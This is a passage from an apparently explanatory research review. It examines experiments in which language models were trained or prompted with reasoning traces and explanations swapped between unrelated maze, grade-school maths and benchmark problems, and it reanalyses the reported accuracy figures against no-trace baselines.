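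A model can evidently learn to solve mazes without writing a meaningful trace. But a model trained on correct traces may still get the path from its trace, while the other model works it out from the maze itself. When the model trained on correct traces solved a Wilson maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time, which fits this possibility but doesn't prove it. Testing it would require replacing the trace at test time, as in the experiments on chains of thought in the previous section.

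### Swapping only some of the traces

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes with only some of the traces swapped. Accuracy fell from 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped to 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters, but with all of them swapped, it matched or exceeded accuracy with correct traces. The share of solved mazes with a valid trace fell from 84.9% with a quarter swapped to 30.3% with three quarters.

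The researchers conclude that traces need to be consistent but don't need to be correct. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the same curve to argue that people should stop treating traces as a record of reasoning. They suggest that "a consistent pattern in the training data" may be what helps the model.

The curve could also arise because a model can either read the path off its trace or work it out directly from the maze. With half the traces swapped, only 25,000 mazes train it to use the first method, and the other 25,000 train it to ignore the trace. Accuracy would then dip in the middle of the curve even if a model trained only on correct traces relied heavily on their content.

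A further experiment makes the swapped traces look less useful. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces written in English. These are the percentages of mazes solved:

| Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
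| none (solutions only) | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The paper calls these results largely consistent with the earlier ones and emphasises how much the model trained on swapped traces improved on the model without fine-tuning. But on four of the five types of maze, training on solutions alone helped as much or more, so swapped traces added nothing, whereas correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes by 21 points. The researchers caution that Qwen may have seen maze problems before and needed to learn only the format of the answer.

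### Traces from other maths problems

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on the maze study, tried the swap on grade-school maths and got a very different result. They used iGSM, which generates artificial word problems in which each quantity depends on others. Each trace shows the calculation of the necessary quantities, one sentence at a time. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22. A program can check each step against the problem.

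The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. In the swapped version, each training problem came with its own correct answer but the trace from another, independently generated problem.

In one test problem, a bass has 11 of a certain bone, a shark has as many of another, and the question is how many bones the shark has. The model trained on swapped traces began with "Define Canned Peas's Ingredient as b; so b = 0", moved on to canned broth, finished its calculation at 0, and then correctly answered 11. For a problem about reptiles in a newt enclosure, it wrote almost the same trace with different letters and again answered correctly. The similarity makes sense because nothing in a problem indicates which unrelated trace will follow it in the training data. The most likely prediction is therefore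 a generic trace, which may serve as little more than filler.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| swapped, same number of operations | 81.4 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 17.1 |
| none | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

### Why the no-trace model changes the reading

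The swapped traces didn't help. The model trained on them scored 81.7% without a single valid trace, while the model that learned to answer without any trace scored 87.6%. Puduppully and colleagues take the 81.7%, which resembles the maze result, to show that a trace can be "pure ritual". But the model could already work out most of these answers without a trace, and learning to write an irrelevant one first seems to have made it slightly worse.

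Most of the test problems are short, so the average also obscures how quickly accuracy fell as problems got longer. On problems with up to four operations, nearly every answer was right with either swapped traces or no trace. At ten operations, accuracy was 36.6% with swapped traces and 58.2% with no trace. At 20, both were close to the roughly 15% that always answering zero would score. Zero is often the correct answer because multiplying anything by zero gives zero.

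Clean traces, by contrast, raised accuracy at 20 operations from 18.0% to 83.3%, a difference far too large to be due to chance variation in training. The 5.9-point gap between swapped traces and no traces is less certain, because the researchers report only one run of the no-trace model. A second run with swapped traces scored 79.9%, which differs from the no-trace score in the same direction.

In the random swap, a problem that needs twelve operations might receive a trace with three, so the model would learn to write traces of the wrong length, which might be too short for working out the answer. The variant matched on number of operations avoids this by taking each trace from a problem that needs exactly as many operations. Its accuracy was within a point of the random swap's at every level in the table, so the wrong length was not the main reason swapped traces failed.

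The variant still did not match donors to recipients by answer. Donors with the same answer would be easy to find, since there are only 23 possible answers, but every swapped trace would then end with the recipient's correct answer. A model trained on these traces could learn to work out the answer while writing the trace and then copy it.

Puduppully and colleagues also damaged traces without swapping them between problems. They jumbled the word fragments in the first 30% of sentences in each training trace and left the rest intact. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace either, but it scored 74.9% on problems with 15 operations and 43.5% on those with 20, far above the model with no trace. When they jumbled the entire trace, accuracy on problems of up to 15 operations was 66.6%, worse than with no trace. The benefit of the partly jumbled traces therefore probably came from the readable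 sentences, which were about the right problem.

### Why mazes and maths gave different results

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what makes a test problem hard. An unfamiliar type of maze has a new layout on a grid of the same size, whereas a harder maths problem needs a longer chain of calculations. Each calculation depends on earlier ones, so the content of the trace matters more. The proof in *Ceiling of a Task* is consistent with this explanation.

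This explanation fits the results on problems harder than those in training. It doesn't explain why swapped traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3% on familiar mazes but didn't help on familiar maths problems.

The amount of training may be part of the reason. At the batch sizes the two papers give, the maze models saw about two million examples, counting repeats, and the maths models about 51 million. Even a trace from the wrong maze shows which cells are next to each other and how to measure distance on the grid. A model with relatively few solutions to learn from could benefit from that extra practice. Qwen3-8B had probably learned this in pretraining, which would explain why it gained nothing from swapped traces. Training the small solutions-only model on many more mazes would test this idea.

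The answers also differ in form. A maze model writes its path one move at a time and can keep working on the problem as it does so. A maths model must give a single number straight after the trace, so it has no later chance to calculate if the trace was irrelevant. This could help explain why swapped traces did so little harm in mazes, but not why models trained on solutions alone did so much worse.

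The maths results are evidence against the idea that only a consistent pattern matters. Every trace in the fully swapped maths data was unrelated to its problem, so the pattern was as consistent as in the swapped maze data. The model still failed on long problems, most of which it could solve with clean traces.

Kambhampati and colleagues also cite a study in which a small model learned from reasoning that contained largely incorrect mathematical operations and still improved significantly on the base model. As with Qwen3-8B, that comparison can't show that the faulty reasoning helped, because the model might have improved just as much if it had learned from the answers alone.

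### Swapped explanations in prompts

A language model can also learn a task from worked examples in its prompt, without further training. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* tested whether the explanations in these examples have to match their questions and answers. The study covered four models and six benchmarks, including e-SNLI, ECQA and tests of sarcasm, logic and grade-school maths. Each prompt contained six examples. The researchers kept the questions and answers and replaced each explanation with a random one from the same dataset.

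The explanations came from four sources. Averaged over models and benchmarks, swapping them changed accuracy by the following amounts:

| Source of the explanations | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| the tested model itself | −3.8 |
| people (ECQA and e-SNLI only) | −5.2 |
| o3-mini | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −10.2 |

Among the 20 combinations of benchmark and explanation source, the only clear gain was 6.3 points, on the sarcasm benchmark SNARKS with the models' own explanations. There was also a gain of 0.2 points on ECQA with human explanations.

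The researchers measured these changes against prompts containing the six examples whose self-written explanations, for each model, scored highest on the averaged faithfulness metric described in the previous section. Because the swapped prompts kept the same questions and answers, a change in accuracy can't come from different questions or answers. With the models' own explanations, however, the swap replaced a high-scoring explanation with a random one, which was neither selected for faithfulness nor matched to its question. Losing the selection probably accounts for little of the average drop, since choosing examples this way had raised average accuracy by only about one point over choosing them at random.

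The paper also reports accuracy for the same examples without explanations, which is as useful a baseline here as it was for the maths problems. The next table uses GPT-4o-mini's explanations and gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models. Each figure in the last column is the accuracy with matched explanations plus the reported change.

| Benchmark | No explanations | Matched | Swapped |
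|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 80.4 | 77.0 | 64.6 |
| e-SNLI | 73.7 | 74.3 | 58.1 |
| SNARKS | 61.4 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Boolean expressions | 73.2 | 92.6 | 74.5 |

On e-SNLI and ECQA, models did much worse with swapped explanations than with none. Swapping removed nearly all the benefit of explanations on Boolean expressions, where the model has to decide whether a logical formula is true, but most of the benefit remained on SNARKS, a sarcasm task. A model may learn what to look for from an explanation of why a sentence is sarcastic, even if that explanation is paired with the wrong example. The researchers likewise suggest that explanations from the same dataset can contain useful cues about the task.

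The one clear gain from swapping was on SNARKS, where the models' own matched explanations had lowered accuracy from a baseline of 61.4% to 55.2%. Swapping them brought accuracy back to 61.5%, which only undid that drop.

Because the researchers didn't match labels, a swapped explanation could contradict the answer printed with it. In the Boolean task, an example with the answer "true" might have come with an explanation of why some other formula is false. The drop therefore reflects both the mismatch between explanation and example and the loss of the label signal, as in any unrestricted shuffle. Each benchmark had between 168 and 310 instances, so for the tasks with only two or three labels, it would have been easy to swap explanations between instances with the same label.

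Boshi Wang and colleagues found that prompt examples with incorrect reasoning kept most of the benefit of correct ones, provided the steps were relevant and in a sensible order. Randomly swapping explanations leaves the reasoning in each one intact but makes it irrelevant to its example, which may be why swapping can do more damage than a plain mistake.
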